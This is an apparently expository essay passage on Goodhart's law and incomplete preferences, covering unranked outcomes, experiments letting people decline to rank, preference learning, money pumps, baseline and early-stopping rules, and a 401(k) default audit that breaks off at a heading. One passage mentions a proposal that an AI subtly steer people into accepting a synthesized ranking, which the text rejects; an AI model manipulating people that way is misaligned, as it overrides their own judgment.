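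Diana may not have been wrong about any fact. She could fully understand exercise when tired and still want to be left alone. Unless an analyst has some reason beyond her choices to trust one state over the other, both sets of choices stay in the domain and the two policies are unranked. The analyst can still report that her choices ranked the policies before the nudge, and that the trainer's action produced the choices that removed the ranking.

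## Judging whether an unranked outcome is a failure

Some outcomes, like the chocolate that replaced the office apples, will remain unranked against the baseline even after an analyst has tested the proxy for reversals and set aside the choices that the optimizer produced. The reason the two options are unranked partly determines whether such a switch is harmless, undefined or a distinct kind of failure.

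### Four reasons for a missing ranking

Two options might be unranked because they are equally good, because people's choices conflict, or because the record contains too little information about the pair. It might also be vague which of the two is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

The apple and the chocolate can't be equally good, because the crisps are worse than the chocolate but unranked against the apple. The small-improvement test applies the same reasoning to a slightly improved version of one option. If the improved version still doesn't rank above the other option, the original two were not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this test in the 1980s, and Ruth Chang later developed it.

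For example, adding 10 units to the chocolate bar's immediate benefit raises its two values from 100 and 150 to 105 and 160, while the apple stays at 112.5 and 125. The new bar beats the old one in both frames but is still unranked against the apple. The bar would need more than 25 extra units to beat the apple in both frames, and the size of that improvement roughly measures how strong the conflict is.

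The size of the improvement also matters because people can fail to notice small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, separate real conflict from limited discernment. Suppose a person has a single utility but can't detect differences of 1 or less. She ranks neither of two options worth 9.5 and 10. If the first improves to 10.8, she can tell that it got better but still can't rank it against the second. The test correctly shows that the original options were not equal, but she couldn't rank them only because she couldn't tell that the second was better. An improvement of more than twice her threshold would always produce a ranking, so limited discernment cannot explain why options remain unranked after an improvement that large.

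| Reason | What the analyst finds | What follows about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Any noticeable improvement to either option puts it ahead | It is harmless |
| Missing evidence | People rank the pair once they have more information or experience | It may be a real loss that nobody has detected |
| Conflicting choices | Informed choices reverse between frames or people | The criterion doesn't settle it |
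| Vagueness | People understand both options, but "better" has no sharp boundary | It may be neither true nor false that it was a loss |

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret pairs of options that fail the test for equality even when nobody lacks information. Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, from a terrible one up to Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than the terrible sculptor. Chang thinks a small improvement in one artist can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo, even though neither is more creative and they are not equal.

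John Broome argued in 1997 that these cases are better understood as vagueness. As the sculptors improve, there seems to be no exact point at which "Mozart is more creative" stops being true. Broome combines this with the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He concludes that the series can't contain both sculptors for whom the comparison is vague and sculptors for whom it is definitely false that either artist is better. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the principle.

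If the snacks are on a par, it is definitely false that the switch from apples to chocolate left the workers with something worse. If the comparison is vague, that claim may be neither true nor false, which is a weaker defense of the employer. P* doesn't distinguish the two readings, because it records only whether people's choices conflict.

### Experiments that let people decline to rank

Most choice experiments force people to pick something, so they can't show directly whether people have gaps in their preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers paid participants according to what their answers implied about other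 gambles, and ignored any comparison marked "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to rank the pairs they were sure about, but not to guess on the rest.

Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50. Participants also distinguished not knowing from judging two options equal. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

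The unranked gambles tended to be further apart than the tied ones. For one of Nielsen and Rigotti's two reference gambles, the average distance between the payoffs was 9.2 for unranked pairs and 6.0 for tied pairs. If this holds outside the laboratory, an optimizer that moves people far from the baseline will produce more comparisons that they find hard.

Uncertainty about the odds did little to explain why participants reported gaps. Of those who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported one. Missing information about the payoffs mattered much more. The researchers hid some payoffs from a separate group of 200 or wrote them as awkward formulas, and 76% of that group said at least once that they didn't know. The same answer can therefore come from missing evidence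 or from conflict, so an analyst should supply the missing facts and ask again before calling it conflict.

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the participants make the same comparisons without the option of declining. People then contradicted 14% of the strict rankings they had given when they were free to decline, and 95% of participants contradicted at least one. The researchers interpret these reversals as a sign of gaps that people don't know they have. The 95% figure is weak evidence for this, because someone who made 45 strict rankings and had a 14% chance of reversing each would almost certainly reverse at least one. The better evidence is that people reversed their rankings most often on the questions where other participants most often said they didn't know.

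Other experiments have found gaps in people's preferences with different methods. About half of the subjects in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) made patterns of choices that fit incomplete preferences but not complete ones. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) let people put off choosing. Most of those who did so departed from standard rational choice mainly by deferring, rather than by choosing inconsistently, and a model with incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behavior better than the standard model. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people could select several options from a menu, with no risk involved. Stable preferences that allow for ties, gaps or both explained the choices of nearly 60% of them well.

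These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate of how common gaps are. Many people seem to have some gaps, but in simple choices the gaps affect few comparisons. This fits Bouacida and Martin's finding that P* left little unranked among payment plans and groceries.

### What forced comparisons leave out

Developers usually train AI systems on comparisons in which the annotator must pick a winner. Benavoli and colleagues show what this can do to someone whose preferences conflict. In their model, a person has two utilities and, when forced to choose, takes a weighted average of them, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next.

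Suppose a worker takes a weighted average of each snack's two values, as if they were on a common scale. The weight on the on-the-spot value averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chocolate scores 25 higher on that value and 12.5 lower on the other, so the worker picks it whenever the weight is above one third, which is about 95% of the time. An AI system that assumed a single utility would conclude that the worker prefers chocolate and makes a mistake one time in twenty.

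This conclusion affects whether the system asks the worker. In the model, an AI assistant can act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. If the assistant is certain about what the person wants and regards them as error-prone, leaving the decision to them is never its best option. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people can report that two options are incomparable, neither acting nor doing nothing beats leaving the decision to a person who makes no real errors.

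Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, looked for signs of conflict in interviews with 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person had talked through three comparisons. They found hesitation, explicit statements of difficulty or similar signs in 18 of the interviews, and in 8 the signs appeared in at least two of the three comparisons.

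They then simulated people choosing among candidates with five features. When torn, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favored the candidate most like themselves. A standard learning method treated all their answers as ordinary preferences. The decision rules it learned lost little on average, between 0.5% and 2.6% of the typical difference between the best and worst choices. The worst-case losses were 21% for the coin flippers, 17% for those who followed their top priority, and 39% for those who favored people like themselves.

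Flanigan and Si calculated those losses by giving each simulated person a true set of weights, so their results show the loss from forcing an answer when a right answer exists. When no right answer exists, the forced answer completes the person's ranking, and the data no longer show whether it came from a coin flip, a priority or a bias.

Discarding the difficult comparisons doesn't solve the problem. In one simulation with moderate indecision, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) was 0.34 when the learning method dropped undecided answers and 0.014 when it used them. The error was almost the same whether or not people could separate conflict from indifference. That distinction matters a great deal for judging a proxy, however, because an indifferent person loses nothing from the switch. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people might say they are undecided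 just to save effort.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "incomparable" as a fourth label beside better, worse and equal. Their example is a self-driving car whose two possible routes differ in speed and safety. In their model, the label becomes more likely as the objectives disagree more strongly about two options. They note that people may also choose the label because a question is ambiguous or information is missing, and that the usual practice is to discard all such answers without checking which reason applies. Their model assumes the label reflects conflict between objectives, so it doesn't separate the reasons either.

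Keeping the label makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss function. A fitting method may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The developer also has to know in advance how many objectives there are.

### The case for calling the switch harmless

Suppose the analyst has ruled out missing evidence, and informed choices about apples and chocolate still conflict. The simplest verdict is that nothing went wrong. Sen defends a version of this view, on which a reasonable choice needs only to be maximal, or undominated. His example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. Eating from either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey should pick one, even if it can't show that its choice is the best.

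Bernheim and Rangel call any undominated option, such as the chocolate, a "weak individual welfare optimum". On this view, someone who objects to the chocolate has to name a better snack, and no snack is ranked above it.

The verdict also has a practical advantage. If every move to an unranked outcome were a failure, people would have to keep almost any arrangement they started with. Under a criterion that requires a large group to agree, nearly every policy change would count as a failure, including the repeal of an earlier policy.

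But Sen's story is easier than the employer's case in two ways. First, the donkey's alternative is to starve, which is worse than either haystack, whereas the workers already had apples, and no option on the menu is better than apples. Second, the donkey chooses for itself, and that a person may reasonably choose either of two options doesn't show that someone else may choose for them. The verdict is also very permissive, since it covers even the reminder app at its highest intensity, when the learner's evening choices favor every other setting over that one.

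### The case for calling it undefined

Some AI alignment researchers hold that people have no "true values" against which anyone could score a proxy. They argue that a person is a physical system, and that to describe such a system as having preferences, someone has to decide which of its conflicting statements to trust and how to extend them to new situations. Equally reasonable decisions can lead to different preferences, and even complete knowledge of the person's brain would not single one out. If that is right, there is no fact about which snack is better until someone makes those decisions, and so no loss to the workers.

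In the employer's case, if the evidence never favors one completion of the ranking over the others, the analyst can't use true values to judge the switch, whether or not they exist. These considerations may show only that true values are hard to find. A description of someone's preferences might be good enough for every practical purpose even if nobody knows how to identify it.

Another objection is that preferences may depend on circumstances. A person could have one consistent set of preferences at work and another at home, together with a consistent view about where to be. This would fill some gaps in the ranking, since the analyst could serve apples where people want apples. Others would remain because people also choose inconsistently within one setting, and their views about which setting is best can depend on the setting they are in, as Bob's did once he became a conspiracy theorist.

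The most interesting reply is that Goodhart's law is still a warning to people whose goals are indefinite, because it is an impossibility result. Such a result is stronger when its assumptions make the task easier. Assuming that true values exist makes it easier to design a proxy, because the designer then has a definite target.

But the reply doesn't settle whether a particular proxy has failed. Each completion is a definite goal, so the usual results apply to it, and optimization may at some point do badly by every completion. But that point can differ between completions, so there may be no single outcome that all of them rank as worse. Without a single definite goal, what counts as failure also changes, which is why the library could choose from a range of exchange rates.

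Some claims of failure are also well defined without true values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies proxies that omit some of the features that matter. When resources are limited, maximizing such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. If, for at least one of those features, the baseline is better than every feasible outcome with that feature at its lowest level, optimization must eventually leave people worse off than they were at the baseline. This argument needs only a ranking of outcomes, which Neth notes can be incomplete.

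In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Starting with 3 units of each, optimization ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If a unit of each counts equally, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Suppose a second completion gives happiness three times as much weight as beauty. The total then rises from 12 to about 12.7, so a criterion that requires both completions to agree leaves the result unranked against the baseline. Beauty still drops to zero, but Neth's condition no longer holds, and the criterion doesn't count the change as a loss.

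The "undefined" verdict is therefore the right answer to whether the workers are better or worse off with chocolate than with apples. It would be wrong to apply it to a dominated option such as the crisps.

### The case for a separate kind of failure

Researchers who reject the idea that people have true values can still explain what worries people about optimization by comparing one way of inferring a person's values with other reasonable ways. As in Alexander's train-line analogy, these methods give similar results in familiar situations but can give different ones under optimization. These differences arise through the usual mechanisms of Goodhart's law.

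Suppose a music service fits five models to a listener's past choices, and all five predict that she would rate her favorite album about 9 out of 10. Four predict that she would rate a 14-hour drone recording 1 out of 10. The fifth, which scores long tracks higher because she likes them, predicts 60. The drone's average is 12.8, so a service that maximizes the average will play it. If exactly one model were correct and the service considered each equally likely to be that one, following the average might be a sensible gamble. If all five are imperfect descriptions of the listener, the strange score is a reason to stay with music on which they agree.

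Further optimization may produce conditions in which it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences about the result. Someone whose choices change with every rewording of a question, even after a careful explanation, gives an analyst almost no basis for attributing preferences to them. On this view, reaching such conditions is bad in itself, and people shouldn't expect to find a wonderful outcome among them.

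It is hard to decide which other versions of the criterion should count. Any choice between two undominated options goes against at least one completion, so if conflict with some reasonable version were enough to make a choice a failure, the apples would be a failure as well as the chocolate. The separate verdict needs better grounds than such conflict, and three are worth testing.

The loss according to one completion can keep growing without any reversal, as it does when the reminder app raises its intensity. But the gain according to another completion grows at the same time, and refusing to move means giving up that gain. The size of a loss is also meaningful only if the completions share a scale. A large loss is a good reason to examine a proxy closely, but it doesn't show on its own that people are worse off.

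Second, a check for reversals can't detect the movement, so the analyst should measure it separately. But this limitation of the test doesn't make the outcome a failure.

The third complaint is that the decision-maker uses the proxy to decide between options that the person's own choices don't rank. This fails as a general complaint, because every decision among unranked options does the same. If the employer keeps the apples, the workers who want chocolate on the spot don't get it, and nobody asked them about that either. A narrower complaint is still possible, about how the decision was made and what else the decision-maker could have done.

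### Circumstances that should affect the verdict

Whether an unranked outcome is a failure depends partly on whether an available option ranked above the baseline. Suppose an employer replaces the crisps it hands out at the office with apples because apples score highest on a health index. The apples are undominated, but they are unranked against the crisps, which people prefer when they choose on the spot. Chocolate was also available and ranks above crisps in both frames. The employer could have switched to chocolate, which every completion of the ranking counts as an improvement, but switched to apples, which at least one completion counts as a loss.

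This means that the employer needs a further reason. Evidence that people misjudge the effects of crisps when they are hungry might be a good one, since it could justify pruning some of the on-the-spot choices. The apples are still not worse than the chocolate, and a worker who wanted to eat healthily may be delighted with them. If the baseline is apples, no snack on the menu ranks above it, so the employer has not passed up a higher-ranked snack by switching to chocolate.

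Reversibility matters because it leaves the decision open. If the workers dislike the chocolate, the apples can come back tomorrow, and a trial may provide new evidence. If a town sells its only park, later residents can't try both arrangements and decide for themselves. The right to go back isn't enough if few people will use it or if the change has lasting effects, as X's algorithmic feed did.

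The most important circumstance is who chose the completion, and why. Chang suggests in later work that when two options are on a par, people can create a reason for one by committing to it. A worker who decides to become someone who eats apples has such a reason, and an employer can't make that commitment for her. Broome's reading also leaves a role for the person affected. If no fact settles which snack is better, whoever decides can't appeal to special knowledge, so leaving that person out is harder to justify.

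Suppose that whenever the workers' own choices leave snacks unranked, the employer favors the supplier that pays the largest rebate. The workers get an undominated snack each day, so no single choice looks wrong. Over a year, though, the employer has settled every such case in the supplier's interest. A coin toss would have favored nobody, and a vote would have given the workers a say. An analyst can look for this pattern by checking whether a third party's gain predicts which option the proxy favors in unranked pairs.

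These considerations support a limited version of the third verdict. The failure is that someone made a choice that belonged to another person, who isn't necessarily worse off as a result. The retailer that moved its customer's spending from 80/20 to 50/50 is a fairly clear case. No split ranked above her old one, and she could change back the next month, but the retailer picked the high anchor as its standard without asking her. The analyst should report that the two splits are unranked and that the retailer chose between them. If the customer had picked that standard herself, knowing what it would do to her spending, the same box would be harmless.

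## Choosing how to act where the criterion gives no ranking

A person who has to act must choose even when the criterion doesn't rank the options. The employer has to put some snack on the tray, and a developer has to release some version of an app. Such decisions often come in series, and the last option chosen can be worse than the first even if no single change was clearly for the worse. Any rule for choosing among unranked options should prevent that.

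Suppose the language app has three versions. Each version has two scores, one from the learner's morning choices and one from their evening choices. The criterion ranks one version above another if the first scores higher on both.

| Version | Morning score | Evening score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The developer replaces A with B, which has a better morning score and a worse evening one. Later the developer replaces B with C, which has a worse morning score than B and a better evening one. The criterion does not rank B against A or C against B, so an analyst who compares each version only with the one before it will miss that C is worse than A on both scores.

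### Proxies that change between steps

If the criterion ranks A above C, a developer using a single fixed proxy can't move from A to B and then to C, provided the proxy never reverses a ranking and the developer never accepts a lower score. Such a proxy scores A above C, so at least one of the two moves would lower the score.

However, developers often refit their proxies as new data come in. Suppose most of the early data come from mornings, so the first proxy gives the morning score a weight of 0.9 and the evening score 0.1. A then scores 3, B scores 4.6 and C scores 2, and the developer releases B. By the next release, most of the data come from evenings, so the morning weight is 0.1 and the evening weight is 0.9. B now scores 1.4 and C scores 2. A would score highest, at 3, but the developer has retired it, so C replaces B.

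Both proxies are weighted sums with positive weights, so both pass the reversal test. Each also selected an undominated version from those available at the time. The failure appears only when C is compared with a version that is no longer available.

A planner who approves changes one at a time may approve two steps that add up to a change the planner would never have approved. Using the right relation can avoid this, but R*, the weakest of the three that Bernheim and Rangel define, may not, because it need not be transitive. Under R*, a change passes if the learner ever chooses the new version when the old one is available. If she chooses B over A in the morning and C over B in the evening, both changes pass, even though she may never choose C when A is available.

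R′ is stricter. B is no worse than A under R′ only if the learner is also willing to pick B whenever she picks A. In the evening she picks A alone, so R′ blocks the first step. A series of R′ steps cannot end at an option that the starting point beats under P*, because the steps and that ranking would form the kind of cycle that Bernheim and Rangel prove impossible. In their words, a planner who uses R′ and P* "cannot be turned into a 'money pump.'"

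This protection can also block improvements. Suppose the developer could build a fourth version, with scores of 4 and 4, but only by releasing B first. The fourth version is better than A on both scores, yet a planner who applies R′ to each step never leaves A. If the planner knows the whole route in advance and is confident of completing it, it makes more sense to compare the first version with the last.

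### Money pumps and options already given up

Philosophers use examples like this one to argue about whether incomplete preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that people with some pattern of preferences would, in some situation, pay for an outcome they could have had for free, even though they knew from the start which choices they would face.

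Gustafsson opens with a story about preferences that run in a circle. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant one to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original offer and $60 less. P* has no circles, so someone who follows it is safe from this money pump. But Gustafsson holds that there is also a compelling money pump against people with gaps in their preferences.

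Thornley (2023) disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems*. He discusses a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar less. This person might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The three options have the same structure as versions A, B and C. Thornley points out that the person's preferences don't force them to make both trades, and that they can avoid doing so with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

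He also shows that this policy never requires people to act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and people know what is coming and plan for it. A conflict could arise only if the policy ruled out one option and left only a worse one. The option they had turned down would then be better than both, so someone who looked ahead would not have turned it down.

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether the past should matter. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available. Under Thornley's policy, whether someone holding the album may take the cheaper egg depends on whether they once turned down the better one. This dependence on the past may be a fair objection to a theory of individual rationality. The objection has less force against a developer who acts for other people, because a learner who ends up with version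 C can reasonably complain that the developer had version A and gave it up.

The policy requires keeping a list of retired options and comparing every proposal with the whole list, not just with the current option. This would have stopped the move from B to C. The policy needs an exception for cases where every option still available is worse than something on the list.

P* also need not be transitive. In Bernheim and Rangel's three-option example, a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked. A planner who has moved from a to c and is then offered b must either accept b, which is worse than a, or refuse it, though it is better than c. This can't happen when each frame produces its own consistent order, as with the app.

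John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to any loss. His example was someone who keeps whichever pizza they have, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he reverses that view and argues that a system with incomplete preferences can commit in advance to more complete ones and do better even by its original standards.

For example, suppose the developer expects to consider many small changes. Half of them raise the morning score by 4 and lower the evening score by 1, and the other half raise the evening score by 4 and lower the morning score by 1. A planner using R′ rejects every one. A planner who commits to accepting them all raises both scores by an average of 1.5 per change, even though no single change raises both.

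This is a good reason to set a policy for a whole class of decisions instead of judging them one by one, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular complete ranking. In the example, a developer would accept all the changes at any exchange rate between the two scores from just over 1/4 to just under 4, and the argument gives no reason to choose one of these rates over another.

### Four rules applied to the reminders

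These conditions rule out some ways of acting but don't determine which unranked option to pick. The daily reminders example shows how widely those options can differ. With x reminders, the learner's morning score is u₁ = x and her evening score is u₂ = x − x²/4. The developer can send up to 10, and every setting from 2 to 10 is undominated.

| Rule | Reminders chosen | Evening score | Reminders chosen if u₂ is multiplied by 10 |
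|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated and no worse than sending none | 2 to 4 | 1 to 0 | 2 to 4 |
| Best worst-case score | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Highest average with equal weights | 4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Least maximum regret | 6 | −3 | 3.6 |

The evening score is never above the morning score, so the worst case is always the evening score, which peaks at x = 2. With equal weights, the average of the two scores is x − x²/8, which peaks at x = 4. Regret is the shortfall from the best available score. It is 10 − x in the morning and (x − 2)²/4 in the evening, and the larger of the two is smallest at x = 6, where both equal 4. Minimizing the maximum regret therefore leads to a setting that is worse than no reminders at all, judging by the learner's evening choices.

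Multiplying u₂ by ten doesn't change what the learner would choose, but it changes the answers that three of the four rules give. Those three compare the size of a gain on one score with the size of a loss on the other, and her choices don't determine a common scale for the two scores. The rule based on the baseline gives the same answer as before because it compares each score only with its own baseline value.

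Maximum regret also has the weakness that the score it gives an option depends on which other options are available. If the developer allowed up to 20 reminders instead of 10, the rule would choose 8.7. Maximum regret is therefore not a fixed proxy, so the argument that fixed proxies can't lead step by step to a worse option doesn't apply.

### Doing no worse than the baseline

Carroll and colleagues propose a careful version of the baseline rule for AI systems that can change what people want. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Their objective, ParetoUD, selects an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy improves on. For the reminders, where inaction means the app sends none, this gives the range from 2 to 4.

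Of the eight objectives compared, this is the only one that never selects a policy that some version of the person would rate below inaction. It allows influence, so a tutoring system may change its students as long as its policy scores at least as well as inaction on every reward function. Repeating the rule is also safe if the set of reward functions stays the same, because no step lowers the score on any function, so the whole series doesn't either.

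The rule's weakness is that it may permit no action at all. Bob's original reward function counts every step at which the system shows him conspiracy content as a loss, so inaction is the only policy that passes. That seems right for Bob but wrong for Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer. Her payoffs are the same, so the rule also prevents the trainer from getting her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

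Collapse becomes more likely as the number of reward functions grows, just as unranked pairs become more common when more criteria have to agree. Carroll and colleagues also include every reward function the system can produce. If a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, its actions must therefore be acceptable to that version of Bob, even if it never changes him in that way. An analyst could limit the veto to the reward functions Bob would have without the system, but the guarantee would then no longer cover people whom the system does change.

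The rule also depends heavily on what counts as inaction. For a social media feed, inaction could mean a chronological feed, last year's algorithm or no feed. Suppose the app already sends ten reminders a day and the developer treats that as the baseline. Every lower setting is worse by the morning score, so the rule keeps all ten. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, similarly object that accepting only changes from which nobody loses amounts to defending the status quo, because such changes are rare. The baseline should therefore be the outcome without the optimization, and it should stay fixed when the optimizer produces new outcomes.

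A developer should suspect that the rule is failing if it rejects almost every proposal, including ones that people readily choose when someone offers them directly. The developer should also suspect this if the rule's verdict reverses when one reasonable definition of inaction is swapped for another.

### Worst cases and fixed weights

Where the baseline rule permits no option, or permits a wide range of them, a decision-maker may want a rule that always gives an answer. Judging each option by its worst score seems the cautious choice. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert defend something like it for comparing how well off different people are. Their "safety principle" treats one person as worse off than another if better information about the first person's preferences could show this. An evaluator who follows it may make mistakes, but is less likely to overlook someone who is doing very badly. But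 they note that better information about the second person could sometimes show the opposite, which limits the principle.

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show how this kind of caution can go wrong. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives that had perfect health, perfect social relations and less money. They wanted to find each person's equivalent income, the amount that would make that life exactly as good as the one they had. Respondents could answer "Don't know", and 26% did at least once. For them, the method gives a range of incomes instead of a single figure.

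Anyone who needs a complete ranking then has to decide where in the range to place each person. Suppose one person's range runs from €400 to €1,700, while another's equivalent income is exactly €900. The first person is worse off by the lower bound but better off by the upper bound. In the Dutch data, fewer than half of the people in the bottom tenth by one bound were also in the bottom tenth by the other.

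| | Bottom tenth by lower bound | Bottom tenth by upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Don't know" | 65% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,075 |

The average income in the whole sample was about €1,800. The worst-case rule therefore gave priority largely to people who found the questions hard to answer, and moved people with clearly low well-being out of the priority group. A system that applied this rule to many users could end up devoting most of its effort to those with the vaguest preferences.

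Burone and Decancq prove that any measure that meets four conditions must be a weighted average of the two bounds, and they conclude that no choice of weight is neutral. One of the conditions assumes a constant rate of exchange between the bounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out other ways of combining them, though it is hard to see how any other way would be more neutral.

Equivalent incomes solve one problem by putting everything on a common scale in euros. The developer could similarly find out what the learner would pay to add a reminder in the morning or remove one in the evening. Fixed weights on such a scale are easy to explain and can't lead to a downhill walk. The developer should choose them before seeing which option comes out ahead, then try other reasonable weights and scales. If the chosen setting changes as much as it does in the last column of the reminders table, the result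 mostly reflects the scale.

### Building one ranking from many partial ones

A more ambitious approach tries to infer the weights from the person's own mind. One proposal from AI alignment research starts with the person's partial preferences, which are comparisons along a single dimension with everything else held constant, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor. Researchers would collect these with short hypothetical questions, because long ones can create new preferences. They would also record how strongly the person holds each preference.

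An algorithm would then group similar preferences, extend each group to situations the person has never considered, put the groups on a common scale and add them up into a single utility function that ranks every outcome. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights in this sum. Comparisons involving extreme situations would count for less.

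This method uses more of what people care about than any of the simpler rules, and it gives them some say in resolving conflicts among their own preferences. It also produces a fixed ranking, so it avoids walks unless someone rebuilds the ranking between decisions. Supporters accept that they would be constructing the utility function, not discovering it. They hope the many arbitrary choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version would rule out disasters that nearly all of a person's preferences oppose.

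That hope is more plausible for disasters than for ordinary unranked pairs. Suppose a researcher rescales each of the learner's two scores so that her worst setting counts as 0 and her best as 1, then weights them equally. The combined score peaks at 5.2 reminders. If the learner also says she wants to be someone who sticks with languages, and the researcher therefore gives the morning score twice the weight of the evening score, the peak moves to 8.4. Both settings have lower evening scores than no reminders. With equal weights, allowing up to 20 reminders would move the peak from 5.2 to 10.1.

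Extending preferences to new situations raises harder problems. For example, someone may value the existence of happy minds but not know how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system contains one. It isn't clear that a learning algorithm could answer that question for them.

People may also reject a finished ranking simply because a machine tells them it is theirs. One suggestion is to involve them in building it, which seems sensible. Another is for the AI to subtly steer them toward accepting it, but an analyst should exclude choices produced that way from the evidence. If people understand what the synthesis recommends and still reject it, the developer should treat that as evidence against the synthesis. Large changes in the recommendations after small changes in grouping or scaling are also a bad sign.

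### Stopping early

A developer can also avoid committing to a full ranking by limiting how far the optimization goes, for example with a penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behavior. Karwowski and colleagues developed a more exact method for reinforcement learning. They measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle, which is zero when both rank every policy the same way. Their method requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

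As training continues, the proxy gains less for each unit of change in the policy. The method stops training when that gain falls below the maximum possible gain multiplied by the sine of the angle limit. With a limit of 30 degrees, for instance, training stops when the gain drops below half its maximum. Training further would start to lower the reward under at least one reward function within the limit.

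Karwowski and colleagues assume that one of those functions is the true reward and that the developer doesn't know which. For a criterion with gaps, the developer could use all the completions instead. Optimization would then stop as soon as the score under any completion began to fall. For the reminders, this happens at x = 2. The completions don't need a common scale, because the rule depends only on whether a score falls, not how far.

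In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward that would otherwise have followed an initial rise, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. One reason is that a single reward function can end the process even when most of the others would have kept rising. Similarly, the learner would stay at two reminders, although three are still better than none in both frames. If some completion falls from the first step, as Bob's original reward function does, this rule permits no more than the baseline rule.

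If the true reward lies outside the limit on the angle, the outcome can be as bad as with no early stopping. A developer can check for this by asking people to compare a few outcomes from shortly before the stopping point. If some people already prefer the earlier outcomes, the limit was too narrow. If everyone prefers outcomes from well after the stopping point, it was too wide.

Stopping can be temporary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their results could also show when a system needs more information about the true reward. If the criterion itself doesn't rank the options, the developer instead needs a decision from the people affected.

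### Asking the person affected

Asking has an advantage over every other rule because it leaves the choice with the person whose life it affects. It can also take little effort. Burone and Decancq asked each person at most ten questions, each halving the range of possible answers. Of the 26% who said at least once that they didn't know, most had done so by the fourth question, so a few questions are enough to find many of the gaps.

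Some apparent gaps in the answers may have been misunderstandings, since people who found the questions unclear were more likely to say they didn't know. The first question always offered about half of the respondent's own income, which may have pulled later answers toward that figure. People in poorer health also said "Don't know" more often, perhaps because perfect health was further from their own experience. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert likewise expect people to be less sure of their preferences about lives very different from their own. This uncertainty matters most after heavy optimization.

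The person's answer may also depend on the frame, as the learner's does, so a developer who prefers more reminders can get that answer by asking her in the morning. If the answers follow the default or regularly favor whoever wrote the question, asking has probably become a formality.

Combining this approach with the baseline rule limits the damage. If the developer offers the learner only settings from 2 to 4, she picks 4 in the morning and 2 in the evening. Her choice still depends on when she is asked, but neither setting leaves her worse off than no reminders by either score. If she asks for a higher setting, the developer can allow it after showing her what she chose at other times of day, and should make it just as easy to go back.

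## A full worked audit: default contribution rates in retirement plans

Employees with a 401(k), the standard US workplace pension, usually contribute a percentage of their pay, and many employers match contributions up to a cap. The employer has to set a default contribution rate for new employees who don't choose one. Any default above zero enrolls people automatically, and otherwise they join only if they ask to.

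Automatic enrollment spread from 5% of the plans run by the investment company Vanguard in 2005 to 56% in 2021, according to *Automatic Enrollment with a 12 Percent Default Contribution Rate* (2023). The federal SECURE 2.0 Act now requires it in most plans established after 2022.

An employer could use the share of workers enrolled as a proxy for how good a default is. Another proxy is the number of workers who opt out, meaning they choose a rate other than the default. In 2003, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed minimizing opt-outs as a rule of thumb.

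*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) uses P* as the welfare criterion. It studies new employees at a chemical company, an insurer and a food company, each of which had changed its default.

### Why so many workers keep the default

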